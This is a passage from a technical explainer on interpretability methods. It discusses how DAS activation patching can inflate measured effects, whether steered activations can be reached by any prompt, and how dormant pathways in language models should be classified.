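For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, move the score back. The largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

which comes from the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. If $w$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, replacing the whole activation does nothing, but this direction still has an effect. It combines variation that the output ignores with a direction that the output reads, just as the misleading patch does.

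In the three-unit network, $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$. Replacing the whole activation raises the output by 4, while replacing only its component along the best single direction raises it by about 8.3. An objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour the single direction, even though no natural difference between the two inputs produces an increase of 8.3.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first examined the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss exceeded this effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly could, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, training DAS to match the effect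 of replacing the whole input, the median effect was within 3% of that target.

In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Holding the later attention patterns fixed reduced the sum of these effects by 75%. Learned directions can evidently make later positions give more attention to a position that would otherwise receive little.

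Tanyel and Ayvaz's result need not contradict Liu and Chen's low figure for unmodified models. Liu and Chen counted interventions that both changed the answer and relied heavily on unusual MLP activity, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz counted any significant excess, however small. The excess also ran largely through attention, which Liu and Chen's detector did not constrain.

A model may still use a direction whose measured effect is inflated. The effect of the direction in GPT-2's residual stream was inflated, but there is good independent evidence that the model uses that direction. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that the name-copying heads read, and natural activations differed strongly along it. Tanyel and Ayvaz's numbers also apply only to patches, not to added vectors. An added vector is even less constrained, because its effect is roughly $w\cdot v$ and doesn't require any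 natural variation along $v$. MELBO searches for vectors of a fixed length that cause large downstream changes, so the size of their effects is weak evidence about the model's ordinary computation.

### Unreachable activations

Mishra and colleagues (April 2026) prove that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering, which may seem to settle whether the effect uses the model's ordinary pathway. The proof also covers a vector chosen to make a steered activation match a natural one at one token position, but the two runs almost surely diverge at the next token.

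However, the proof is about exact equality, which almost any shift breaks, even one too small to affect the output. Suppose the reachable values on a number line are the multiples of 0.001. A randomly chosen number will almost surely miss all of them, yet it will never be more than 0.0005 from the nearest. The theorem gives no such bound for language models, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

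In the researchers' tests on three small chat models, a search through the whole vocabulary could recover the original prompt from natural activations, token by token. With steered activations, the search found no match even for the first token, and the nearest candidates were clearly some distance away. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it without the steered behaviour.

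Steering therefore moved the activations less than most token changes would, but in a direction that altered the model's behaviour. Either a non-robust feature or a dormant pathway could explain this. The search also covered only prompts of the same length, so a prompt of a different length might give a closer match. Even an activation that no input can produce can still work through the model's ordinary pathway, as the patch to unit 3 shows.

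### How to class a dormant pathway

A dormant pathway is part of the weights, but natural activations never vary along it, so it cannot predict anything about natural inputs. It is therefore not a useful feature, robust or non-robust, and an effect that depends on it should count as an artefact.

The class applies only to the dormant part of the route. In the GPT-2 example, the connection through the MLP was an artefact, but the name-copying heads that responded to it were part of the ordinary mechanism. The same could be true of a code vector, so finding that the usual code-writing layers respond to it would not show that the vector itself lies along a feature.

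Dormancy also depends on which inputs count as natural. Liu and Chen's pathways were inactive on short sentences about nouns and pronouns, but other text might activate them. A direction that represents a programming language could look dormant if tested only on recipes. Before classing a direction as dormant, researchers need to measure it on a broad sample of text that includes the behaviour. If they find even slight variation that predicts the behaviour, and the later layers respond to variation of that size, the direction is a non-robust feature.
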